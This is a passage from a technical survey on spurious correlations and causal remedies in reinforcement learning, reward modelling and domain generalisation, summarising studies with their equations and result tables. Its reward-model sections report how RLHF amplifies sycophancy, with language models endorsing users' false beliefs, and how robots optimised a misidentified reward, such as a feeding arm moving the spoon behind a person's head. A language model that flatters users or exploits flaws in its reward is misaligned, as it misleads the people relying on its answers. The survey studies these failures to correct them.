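Shaping from the causal bound beat plain SAC in 15 of the 18 settings, though by less than 1% in three of them. The clearest gain was on the one-legged Hopper without its thigh-angle reading, where shaping raised the score from 1,450 to 2,762, compared with about 3,500 for an agent with every sensor. With all four of Hopper's angle readings missing, the shaped agent scored 305 and plain SAC 304, so shaping could not make up for the loss of essential information.

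Memory sometimes worked better than causal shaping. An agent that remembers past readings can often work out a missing one, for example by estimating speed from successive positions. SAC with memory beat causal shaping in six of 18 settings, all on Hopper or a simulated cheetah, and did worse in the other 12. On the cheetah without the angle of its front tip, it scored 7,957, compared with 2,055 for causal shaping. On the four-legged robot, it scored only about a third as much as plain SAC. When a sensor may be missing, memory is probably the better first thing to try because it needs no recorded data, with shaping as the fallback.

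### A confounder whose distribution changes

An agent that chooses its own actions avoids the hospital's problem but can still learn a misleading correlation between parts of the state, such as daylight and traffic. Ding and colleagues developed a form of robust reinforcement learning for this case.

Their state-confounded decision process adds a hidden variable cₜ to the usual Markov decision process. At every step, cₜ comes from a fixed distribution P_c, and each part i of the next state depends on the present state, the action and cₜ:

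sⁱₜ₊₁ ~ Pⁱ(· | sₜ, aₜ, cₜ).

The reward depends only on the state and action. The robust version looks for the policy with the highest value under the worst distribution of the hidden variable within a distance σ of P_c:

max over π of min over P of V(π; P), where distance(P, P_c) ≤ σ.

Ordinary robust reinforcement learning also optimizes for the worst case, but it varies the transition probabilities directly, by up to σ for every state and action. A small σ covers sensor noise but not a festival that fills the roads at night. A σ large enough to cover the festival also allows many changes that could never happen, which makes the policy too cautious. Varying the hidden variable instead allows large changes, but only of the kinds that variable can cause.

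Ding and colleagues prove that the difference can be large. For some problems with T steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each, the ordinary robust policy's total reward in the worst case is lower than theirs by at least T/8, an eighth of the maximum, whatever σ it trained with. They constructed these problems for the proof, so the theorem does not show how often such large differences arise in practice.

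### Swapping parts of the state

An agent cannot change a variable it never sees, so Ding and colleagues' algorithm, RSC-SAC, imitates the effect by altering recorded states:

1. Pick one part i of a recorded state sₜ at random.
2. In the same batch, find the state sₖ that differs most from sₜ in part i while being most similar in every other part. This is the one with the largest value of (sⁱₜ − sⁱₖ)² / Σ_{j≠i} (sʲₜ − sʲₖ)².
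3. Copy part i from sₖ into sₜ.
4. Use a learned model to predict the reward and next state that would follow from the altered state.
5. Train the policy with SAC on a mixture of original and altered data.

For example, step 3 might give a busy daytime scene the brightness of a night scene. The recorded reward and next state may no longer be correct for this new scene, so the algorithm needs a model.

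The model contains a learned causal graph G, a table of ones and zeros that marks which parts of the state and action affect each part of the next state and the reward. Training minimises

(error in the next state)² + (error in the reward)² + λ × (size of G).

The last term encourages the model to drop links it does not need. If the model used brightness to predict how traffic will move, it would reproduce the misleading correlation in the altered data.

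The researchers tested the algorithm on four driving tasks and four robot-arm tasks, each with a correlation that disappeared or changed at test time. In Brightness, daylight correlated with the number of vehicles, and in Door, the door's position correlated with the handle's position. A score of 1 equals SAC's performance in the unchanged environment.

| Task | SAC, shifted | Best of six other methods, shifted | RSC-SAC, shifted | RSC-SAC, unchanged |
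|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Behavior | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Crossing | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| CarType | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Lift | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Stack | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| Wipe | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Door | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

RSC-SAC had the best score on every task after the shift and lost at most 8% in the unchanged environment. Ordinary robust methods were often no better than plain SAC after the shift, and sometimes worse. RSC-SAC does not protect against every kind of disturbance. With strong random noise on the Lift task, it scored 0.44 and plain SAC scored 0.46.

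Both the swaps and the graph contributed. On Behavior, the score fell from 1.02 to 0.66 without the perturbation rule and to 0.51 without the graph. A simpler remedy, penalising SAC for using many inputs, helped when the misleading variable was irrelevant to the task, but not when both correlated variables mattered, as with the door and its handle, because the policy cannot drop either one.

The share of altered data also matters. RSC-SAC performed well in both environments when it altered between 20% and 70% of the data. With only 1% altered, it was no more robust than SAC. Above 80%, it did badly in both environments because the policy became too cautious.

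The main weakness is that the swap rule does not distinguish a misleading correlation from a real causal link. If a robot is holding a block, swapping the block's position could leave it floating away from the gripper. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that swaps sometimes break real links and reduce performance. Choosing an otherwise similar state makes such errors less likely but does not prevent them. The researchers tested the algorithm only on states described by a short list of numbers, and applying it to camera images would first require a disentangled representation.

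## Reward models: separating quality from what accompanies it

The reinforcement learning agents in earlier sections learned shortcuts even though their reward was correct. For a task such as answering questions helpfully, no program can calculate the reward, so engineers learn it from people. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a network called a reward model to predict the choices. If r(x, y) is its score for answer y to question x, the usual formula (the Bradley–Terry model) is

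P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning then trains a language model, the policy, to write high-scoring answers.

A reward model, like any other predictor, can learn shortcuts. If people tended to choose longer answers, or answers that agreed with the user, the model may reward length or agreement regardless of quality.

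### How optimisation magnifies a shortcut

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens next. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's belief even when it is false. Training usually maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model, π_base. The ideal result is

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)),

where a larger β means stronger optimisation.

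Suppose the original model endorses a user's mistake 20% of the time, and the reward model gives endorsing answers exactly one point more than correcting ones. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of endorsement by e^β. At β = 1 the policy endorses the mistake 40% of the time, and at β = 3 it does so 83% of the time. In general, the average of any behaviour g changes by

Cov(g, exp(βr)) / E[exp(βr)],

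with both terms calculated for the original model's answers. A behaviour therefore becomes more common if it tends to accompany high scores. If the original model never endorses the mistake, there is nothing to magnify.

Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions that included a wrong suggestion from the user. For each question, they generated 64 answers endorsing the suggestion and 64 correcting it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then sampled several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. Larger samples increased sycophancy on the questions where the reward model favoured endorsement and reduced it on the others.

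### Three robots with the wrong reward

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) had already found this kind of failure in robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, they trained reward models for three simulated tasks, each on 52,326 comparisons. They generated the comparisons from a known true reward, so human error did not affect the results.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
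|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the learned reward was higher for the poor policy than for the good one, so reinforcement learning had successfully optimized the wrong reward. The reaching arm folded up and spun because speed correlated slightly with the true reward in the recordings. In the feeding task, most recordings showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The reward model learned the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of the distance between them, so it rewarded moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

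Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved performance on the reaching task but not on the feeding task, where the reward model had used a causal variable incorrectly. When the reward model's inputs left out information about the food, which is a causal variable, the feeding robot succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited inputs succeeded 99% of the time. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the problem reward confusion and treats it as causal confusion that arises while learning a reward.

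### What the score should ignore

Current work usually starts from a simple causal graph. A question and its answer have causal attributes zᶜ, such as accuracy and relevance, and nuisance attributes zⁿᶜ, such as formatting. True quality depends only on zᶜ, but a faulty reward model also responds to zⁿᶜ. The property engineers want is

r(x, y) = r(x, y′) whenever y and y′ differ only in zⁿᶜ.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) aims for statistical independence between the score and the non-causal factors zⁿᶜ. But if accurate answers tend to be longer, even a perfect score will correlate with length. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) allows this correlation because it makes a weaker assumption, that quality is independent of the nuisance attributes given the question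 and the causal attributes.

The correlation between an answer's length and its quality can come from a confounder in the strict sense. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a hidden variable, user engagement, that increases both. An ordinary regression gave length a weight of about 0.53, although length had no effect on preference in the simulation. A causal adjustment reduced the weight to about zero.

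### CausalRM: splitting the representation

Yang and colleagues' method, CausalRM, tries to separate the two kinds of attribute inside the reward model:

1. A language model turns the question and answer into a list of numbers, h.
2. An encoder turns h into a causal part zᶜ, with 128 numbers, and a non-causal part zⁿᶜ, with 512.
3. A linear layer calculates the score from zᶜ alone.
4. A decoder tries to rebuild h from both parts together.
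5. An adversary tries to work out from zⁿᶜ which answer people preferred.

All parts except the adversary learn to minimise

L_pref + 0.001 L_KLᶜ + 0.001 L_KLⁿᶜ + 0.001 L_rec − 0.05 L_adv,

while the adversary minimises L_adv. The terms work as follows:

- **L_pref** is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. It makes zᶜ useful for predicting preferences.
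- **L_KLᶜ and L_KLⁿᶜ** measure how far the encoder's distributions for zᶜ and zⁿᶜ are from a standard normal distribution. They limit how much information each part can carry.
- **L_rec** is the squared error in rebuilding h. It discourages the encoder from simply throwing information away.
- **L_adv** is −log σ(a_w − a_l), where a_w and a_l are the adversary's scores for the two answers. The minus sign in front of it pushes the encoder to remove anything that predicts preferences from zⁿᶜ.

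As with disentanglement in general, splitting the representation does not by itself exclude shortcuts. If people preferred longer answers in the training data, minimising L_pref tends to put length in zᶜ, and the adversary penalises leaving it in zⁿᶜ. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal factors are recoverable in principle, but the theorem assumes several environments across which the nuisance factors vary. They train on one pooled dataset, so the evidence for CausalRM comes from its tests rather than from the theorem.

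They compared it with a standard reward model and two others. InfoRM limits the information in the representation without splitting it, and GoalRM learns representations that help distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. Each cell gives accuracy first on test data similar to the training data, then on new datasets.

| Test | Standard | InfoRM | GoalRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting preferences, mathematics | 67.9% / 83.0% | 66.1% / 82.5% | 68.3% / 82.2% | 70.1% / 85.6% |
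| Predicting preferences, dialogue | 70.6% / 59.7% | 70.8% / 59.8% | 71.1% / 60.7% | 72.3% / 62.3% |
| Predicting preferences, dialogue with a misleading phrase | 59.2% / 53.9% | 66.8% / 57.3% | 62.2% / 56.9% | 70.6% / 61.2% |
| Final answers of the trained policy, mathematics | 67.8% / 83.1% | 48.0% / 49.9% | 72.5% / 88.5% | 74.0% / 89.6% |

CausalRM had the best average in every row, but always by less than four points. InfoRM's policy did badly in mathematics because it often left out the final answer in the required format.

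The third row is a test of what Yang and colleagues call sycophantic bias. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in training, then to 30% of both in testing. On familiar data, the standard model lost 11.4 points, InfoRM 4.0 and CausalRM 1.7. Limiting the information thus seems to provide most of the protection. The test shows little about sycophancy, since a fixed opening phrase is much easier to ignore than agreement with a false belief.

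One test of length bias grouped preferred mathematics answers by length and compared the groups' average scores. The standard deviation between groups was 0.03 for CausalRM, compared with 0.12 and 0.09 for two methods designed to remove a known length bias.

A reward model could pass such tests by responding weakly to everything, so the most informative test changes a causal variable. When the researchers replaced only the final answer in a correct solution with a wrong one, CausalRM's score fell 86% of the time and the standard model's fell 65% of the time. Correcting a wrong answer gave similar results. CausalRM also took little extra time to train, at 6.5 hours compared with 6.2 for the standard model.

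### Rewriting answers

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the training data instead of the network. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to add one of these attributes at a time, using the double rewriting from *RATE* to cancel side effects. The reward models' preferences differed from those of the majority of three human judges on 39.4% of the resulting pairs. Some of these biases were present in the training data. For example, when only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

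To correct the models, they took training pairs in which neither answer had the attribute, rewrote the rejected answer to add it, and kept the original preference. Fine-tuning on these pairs reduced the models' disagreement with people to 32.5% and barely changed their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

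Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the models had not favoured lists or sycophancy more than people did. The design probably contributes, because the rewritten answer is always the worse one, so a model can learn that lists are bad rather than to ignore them.

Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, does not require a list of nuisance attributes:

1. A language model lists the attributes that determine quality for a particular question.
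2. It rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them, and the better version becomes the preferred one.
3. The method also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie.
4. It keeps the new examples that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and trains on them together with the original data.

For ties, training minimises −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where Δ is the difference between the scores, and this loss is smallest when Δ = 0. Making an answer clearer in step 2 may also make it longer, which step 3 addresses. Neither version helps with an unrelated question, so the model learns not to reward the extra length by itself.

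In direct comparisons of two answers using the language model Gemma-2-9B, Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for a standard reward model and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier augmentation method. When the models scored each answer separately, Crome's lead over RRM shrank to two points, and Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%). In another test, Crome and the standard model each picked the best of 32 answers. GPT-4 judged Crome's choice better 44.8% of the time and the standard model's better 21.9% of the time, and the rest were ties.

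Reward models can score well on benchmarks by using shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava found that apologetic refusals predicted the label almost perfectly in RewardBench 2's safety questions, and that formatting headers helped predict it in factual ones. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to find such patterns in reward models. The method identified six, and fine-tuning three reward models on data that targeted them improved results on two tests of bias while largely preserving general ability.

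### Corrections that create another bias

Removing one nuisance variable can increase reliance on another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a length penalty:

corrected score = r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens)/100.

Raising λ from 0 to 8 shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words). Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. A likely reason is that dropping a caveat makes an answer shorter and more confident, and reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores.

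A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy. Among 14,375 answers to people whom other readers had judged to be at fault in a dispute, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. But sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction of a reward model's bias from one that overcorrects or creates a new bias. This holds even if someone knows the true quality of every answer in the set, because the policy will write different answers. They surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to rule out these failures. They recommend training at least two different language models against the corrected reward, or using it to choose the best of many answers,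 then measuring the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers. By this standard, CausalRM's gains in final-answer accuracy are better evidence than its length test, which used existing answers.

### When some questions need a longer answer

Part of the link between length and quality is causal. A request for a proof needs a longer answer than a request for a date, and adding a missing step makes a proof both longer and better. A good reward model should therefore give higher scores for useful length but not for padding.

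A fixed length penalty cannot make this distinction, because it subtracts the same amount for every extra word. More flexible corrections can also fail. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested one that estimates how much of the score comes from length and removes that part. Across all answers to a standard set of prompts, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now tended to give shorter ones higher scores.

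Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs have a similar weakness because they penalize an attribute regardless of the question. CausalRM calculates zᶜ from the question and answer together, so it could in principle represent "longer than necessary", but none of its loss terms specifically encourages this, and its tests used attributes that should not have mattered. Of these methods, Crome is best suited to partly causal attributes, because a language model lists the causal attributes separately for each question. A longer answer can score higher if the extra text improves one of them, but the method depends on the list being right.

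Agreement raises the same difficulty, because users are often right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that discouraging agreement can make a model worse at changing its mind when it should. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ only when an answer endorses a false belief. The smallest sufficient penalty for a question is

λ = max(0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)),

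where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) over the original model's endorsing and correcting answers. In the earlier example λ is one point, which returns endorsement to 20%. They prove that this correction changes the optimised policy as little as possible while preventing an increase in sycophancy, but they have not tested it in training.

Engineers can also build the reward from named criteria so that they can inspect the weight on each. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the written principles behind the preference labels discouraged sycophancy. Penalising sycophancy made the language model's ratings of a text depend less on whether the user said they liked it.

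The definition of the criterion matters as much as its weight. The audit in *BiasReducer* (2026) counts length, confidence or agreement as a fault only when the request does not justify it. Like the penalty for unnecessary tool calls, applying this rule requires a judge that can recognise what a request needs. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy trained against an imperfect detector of agreement may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

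## Whether dropping nuisance variables pays, and how to decide

A nuisance variable improves predictions as long as its link with the right output holds, so ignoring it has a price. In the driving example, the sensor rule is right 80% of the time everywhere, while the daylight rule is right 95% of the time where the link between daylight and traffic holds and 50% where it disappears. If the link holds in a share p of deployments, the daylight rule's expected accuracy, in percent, is

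95p + 50(1 − p) = 50 + 45p.

This beats the sensor's 80% only if p is more than two thirds. If the link reverses instead of disappearing, so that daylight matches traffic only 5% of the time, the expected accuracy is 5 + 90p percent, and p must be more than five sixths.

The same calculation works for any remedy. Let C be the accuracy it costs where the link holds, and G the accuracy it gains where the link fails. The remedy pays on average if

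p < G / (G + C).

Engineers can estimate both the loss and the gain by testing with and without the shift. On the Brightness task, RSC-SAC lost 8% of plain SAC's usual score in the unchanged environment and gained 43% after the shift, so it is worthwhile if the link holds in less than about 84% of deployments. Task scrubbing against a background cue gave very different results for two robot models. π₀ lost 9 points in ordinary tests and gained 62 in swapped ones, so scrubbing is worthwhile if the usual pairing holds less than 87% of the time. π₀.₅ lost 40 points and gained 39, so scrubbing is worthwhile only if the pairing holds less than about half the time.

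Stronger remedies can also have larger drawbacks. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two vision-language models on mixtures of ordinary and misleading examples. As the share of misleading examples rose, the models became more accurate on kinds of spurious correlation they had not trained on, but less accurate on ordinary examples.

Averages are the wrong standard if a single bad deployment is unacceptable. The sensor rule has the better worst case whenever the link can fail at all, at 80% against 50%. But if the link holds in 99% of deployments, choosing the sensor rule lowers the average by about 14.6 points to protect the other 1%. The choice also depends on which deployments engineers include. If fog could make the sensor no better than a coin toss, both rules would have a worst case of 50%, and this standard would no longer favour either.

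### What an agent must know to adapt to every shift

A car could do better than either rule by following daylight where the link holds and the sensor elsewhere, which gives an expected accuracy of 80 + 15p. To do this, it must know how changes in its surroundings affect the link. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent which adapts well to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model.

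The changes in their theorem are local interventions, which alter a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting the traffic level to light or moving an object by ten centimetres. A mixture applies several of these with chosen probabilities. If the agent acts optimally under every mixture, its choices are enough to identify the causal graph of all the variables that affect its reward, and their probabilities.

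The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent switches actions. Suppose a car has to choose between cautious and normal driving without any inputs, and earns 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. Traffic is heavy with probability h, which the car has learned but an outside observer does not know. The observer tells the car that someone will clear the road with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. Traffic is then heavy with probability (1 − q)h, so an optimal car drives cautiously only while

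(1 − q)h > 1/2.

If the car switches to normal driving at q = 37.5%, the observer can work out that h = 0.5/0.625 = 80%. The observer then repeats the search, adding that someone has lit the road brightly. The switching point would move if brightness affected how often traffic is heavy, so if it stays at 37.5%, brightness has no such effect.

An agent that falls slightly short of the best possible reward reveals an approximate causal model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may lack weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with a good causal model can work out good policies for new conditions.

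The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent does well under all mixtures of local interventions, on every relevant variable, including hidden ones. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model.
- The agent knows what has changed. Adapting to an unknown change is harder, so the conclusion applies there too.
- The agent's decision does not affect the environment. This fits classification but excludes most reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend further, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title reports such an extension.
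- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, and the environment is not one of the rare, finely balanced cases in which a variable never affects the expected reward.

The theorem does not imply that an agent should drop its non-causal inputs. A causal model of the driving task includes daylight, and an agent with that model would use daylight wherever the link held. The theorem also provides no training method. If the training data cannot reveal which variables cause which, no method can reliably produce such an agent.

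### Tests on real data

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the simpler idea that a predictor should use only the causes of its target. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains, and used published research to sort the inputs. For predicting diabetes, where the domains were racial groups, the sets were:

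- **Causal (4 inputs):** features that almost certainly influence diabetes and that diabetes is unlikely to influence, such as education and former smoking.
- **Arguably causal (17 inputs):** the first four and others, such as obesity and exercise, that diabetes can also affect.
- **All features (25 inputs):** these include consequences of diabetes, such as high blood pressure.

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, and tested them on a new domain. Within the margin of error, models with all features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, in both training and new domains. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common answer. Using only causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. Between domains, accuracy fell significantly less with all features than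 with only causal ones in seven tasks. Models with only causal features did better in just one task, because they predicted the most common answer.

Adding consequences of the target as predictors also improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had them. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, causal methods, including invariant risk minimisation, never beat ordinary training on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found any causes in only one of six tasks.

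The causal sets were sometimes tiny, which explains part of the result. Two hospital tasks had 7,491 features, of which Nastl and Hardt classed only five as causal. A predictor with so little information would do badly even without a shift. But the arguably causal set in those tasks had 1,445 features and still gave no advantage. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the features in each task. Almost none beat the full set, except in a task that involved predicting whether students would answer a question correctly. There, leaving out the skill the question tested improved accuracy, although that skill is clearly a cause.

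### Why theory and tests do not conflict

The usual guarantee for causal predictors concerns the worst case. If the inputs include every direct cause of the target, and the mechanism that produces the target never changes, the causal predictor has the smallest possible maximum error over all interventions on the inputs. But after a mild intervention, a predictor that also uses other inputs can be more accurate. Nastl and Hardt accept this theory and question only how often its assumptions hold.

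Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three tasks with the largest gaps between using only causal features and using all features. Many features classed as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the target changed most between domains, while for many non-causal features that relation hardly changed. Either the classification was wrong or the data lacked important causes, so the condition for the guarantee probably did not hold, in which case it was sensible to use all the features.

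They also simulated a target

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the cause, r is a list of inputs that play the part of non-causal features, and s = 1 in training. A predictor with all the inputs did better when s was still 1 in the test, and worse when s was −1. The size of the effect follows from the formula if x and r are independent. Let the noise have variance 1 and b·r have variance V. Without r, the mean squared error is 1 + V in both tests. With r, it is 1 when the link holds and 1 + 4V when it reverses. Using r therefore saves V in one case and costs 3V in the other, so it pays on average only if the link holds in more than three quarters of deployments.

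Richens and Everitt's agent has to handle every shift, while each of Nastl and Hardt's predictors had to handle only one. An agent that had to predict diabetes after any possible change, including the introduction of a new blood pressure drug, would need to know that diabetes can cause high blood pressure. A predictor that only has to work for one more group of patients can use blood pressure as evidence without knowing this.

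### Whether benchmarks contain harmful shifts

Doubts about special methods go back to *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which compared nine training methods on seven image datasets, using 45,900 networks. Carefully tuned ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy in new domains, compared with 66.0% for invariant risk minimisation and 67.2% for the best method.

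Of the seven datasets, only the coloured digits had a relation between image and label that changed from one domain to another. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using data from the test domain, invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2% on these digits and ordinary training scored 58.5%. When they used held-out data from the training domains instead, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%. The advantage vanished because choosing settings this way favours networks that follow colour. They concluded that a method is incomplete without a procedure for choosing its settings.

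Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that ordinary training often wins because many popular benchmarks lack the shifts that make spurious correlations harmful. The sign of such a benchmark is "accuracy on the line", meaning that models that do better on familiar data also do better on new data. If a shortcut were harmful, relying on it more would raise accuracy on familiar data and lower it on new data. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), Salaudeen writes that a useful test requires the spurious correlation to reverse or become sufficiently weak outside the training data.

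Averaging can also hide harm that a benchmark does capture. For example, if a change to a model raises accuracy by 5 points on 80% of the test examples and lowers it by 10 points on the rest, the average still rises by 2 points. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used test sets for groups of examples on which models that were more accurate on familiar data did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. Their size is stronger evidence than the fact that they exist, because a search for such groups is likely to find some.

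Where the harmful shift is present, special methods can help a great deal. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, a 2026 paper on training for several plausible target distributions, reports gains over ordinary training of 38.9 points on waterbirds and landbirds, 49.5 on photographs of celebrities and 6.6 on coloured digits. The method used a small amount of unlabelled data from the target domain. Several competing methods did worse than ordinary training, so a remedy can fail even when the harmful shift is present.

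*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out a further difficulty with models trained on huge collections from the web. Those collections may already include the supposedly new domains, so a high score may reflect familiarity with them.

These criticisms weaken the case that causal methods are useless, but they do not show that harmful shifts are common in practice. Nastl and Hardt's domains came from real records, and the links there mostly held. A benchmark average is therefore a poor estimate of p for a particular robot or hospital, and engineers need evidence from where they intend to use the system.

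### Bounding the error in an unseen domain

Engineers with no data from the new domain may still be able to calculate a limit on how badly a predictor could do there. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) do this in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*. One of their examples also shows the risk of using only causes as inputs. Ten binary variables cause the target, but a hidden variable flips the target 20% of the time. Another input, W, reveals the hidden variable almost perfectly in the two training domains but is useless in the new one. A further input, Z, is an effect of the target that usually copies it, and does so in the same way in every domain.

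| Inputs used | Error in training domain 1 | Error in training domain 2 | Error in new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The causal predictor is stable, but the by-product predicts much better in every domain. The decision to keep or drop an input should depend on whether the mechanism behind it changes, and a by-product's mechanism can be as stable as a cause's.

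Engineers start by drawing a causal graph and marking each mechanism that might differ in the new domain. The method then considers every structural causal model that fits both the graph and the training data, and finds the highest error the predictor could have in the new domain under any of them:

error in the new domain ≤ maximum error over all compatible models.

There are infinitely many such models, but when the variables are discrete, a finite set of probabilities can describe them all. For example, if a binary X is the only recorded cause of a binary Y, Y can respond in just four ways: it is always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. X can be 0 or 1, so there are eight combinations, and their probabilities describe every possible model, including those with a hidden common cause. The method requires these probabilities to reproduce the training data and unmarked mechanisms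 to stay the same across domains. It then searches for the probabilities that make the error largest. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues use neural networks to represent the mechanisms. They also developed Causal Robust Optimization, which repeatedly improves a predictor to find the one with the lowest worst-case error.

In the driving example, suppose engineers mark only the mechanism that links daylight to the daily schedule as changeable. The sensor rule's error is then 20% in any new city, while the daylight rule's could be as high as 100%, because the link might reverse completely. If they also mark the sensor's mechanism, the sensor rule's error could reach 100% too, and the bounds no longer help them choose. The bounds are therefore only as reliable as the engineers' judgement about what can change. An engineer who forgot that fog affects the sensor would wrongly conclude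 that the sensor rule's error can't exceed 20%.

### Letting a few labelled examples decide

A little labelled data from the new domain can replace much of this guesswork. If daylight and traffic are unrelated there, the sensor rule is right and the daylight rule wrong in 40% of cases, and the reverse is true in 10%. Counting each rule's errors on 50 labelled examples would then pick the sensor rule more than 99% of the time. If the link still holds, the same test would pick the daylight rule more than 98% of the time. Engineers can then choose a rule for each city and get close to the 80 + 15p that would come from always using the better one.

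Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work out how many examples such a choice needs in linear regression. Causal knowledge supplies a list of M sets of inputs that might be stable, and engineers train one predictor on each set using plentiful old data. They can reliably find the best one with n labelled examples from the new domain if its error is lower than the others' by a margin of at least about

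log(M) / n.

This assumes that there is enough old data and that the inputs do not change too drastically. With a smaller margin, no method can reliably match the best candidate, even with unlimited old data. Large shifts tend to produce large margins, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new domain is very different.

The required margin also depends on how engineers use the n examples. If they choose the candidate with the lowest measured error, they may need a margin of about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 examples, ignoring constants. A more careful procedure that combines candidates needs only about 1/n, or 0.01.

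Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why invariance-based methods often perform worse than ordinary training: the training domains usually do not reveal which inputs are stable, and the stable inputs may predict poorly in the domain that matters. Labelled examples help with both problems, because engineers can include larger sets of inputs in the list and reject any that fail on those examples.

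### Gains from knowing the answer in advance

Some impressive results for causal methods come from experiments that skip the hardest step, which is identifying the spurious features. In their survey, da Costa Cunha and colleagues introduce CausalPPO, a version of PPO, and test it on three variants of the pole-balancing task with misleading features added. CausalPPO removed 99.8–100% of the performance gap that those features caused. But it ignores spurious features "by construction", so the experiment measures how much an agent gains when someone specifies which features to ignore, and provides no evidence that an algorithm could find them by itself.

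A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* has the same limitation. Colour agreed with the label 98% of the time in training and 2% in the test. An ordinarily trained predictor fell to 14% accuracy, while one given only the shape stayed near 85%.

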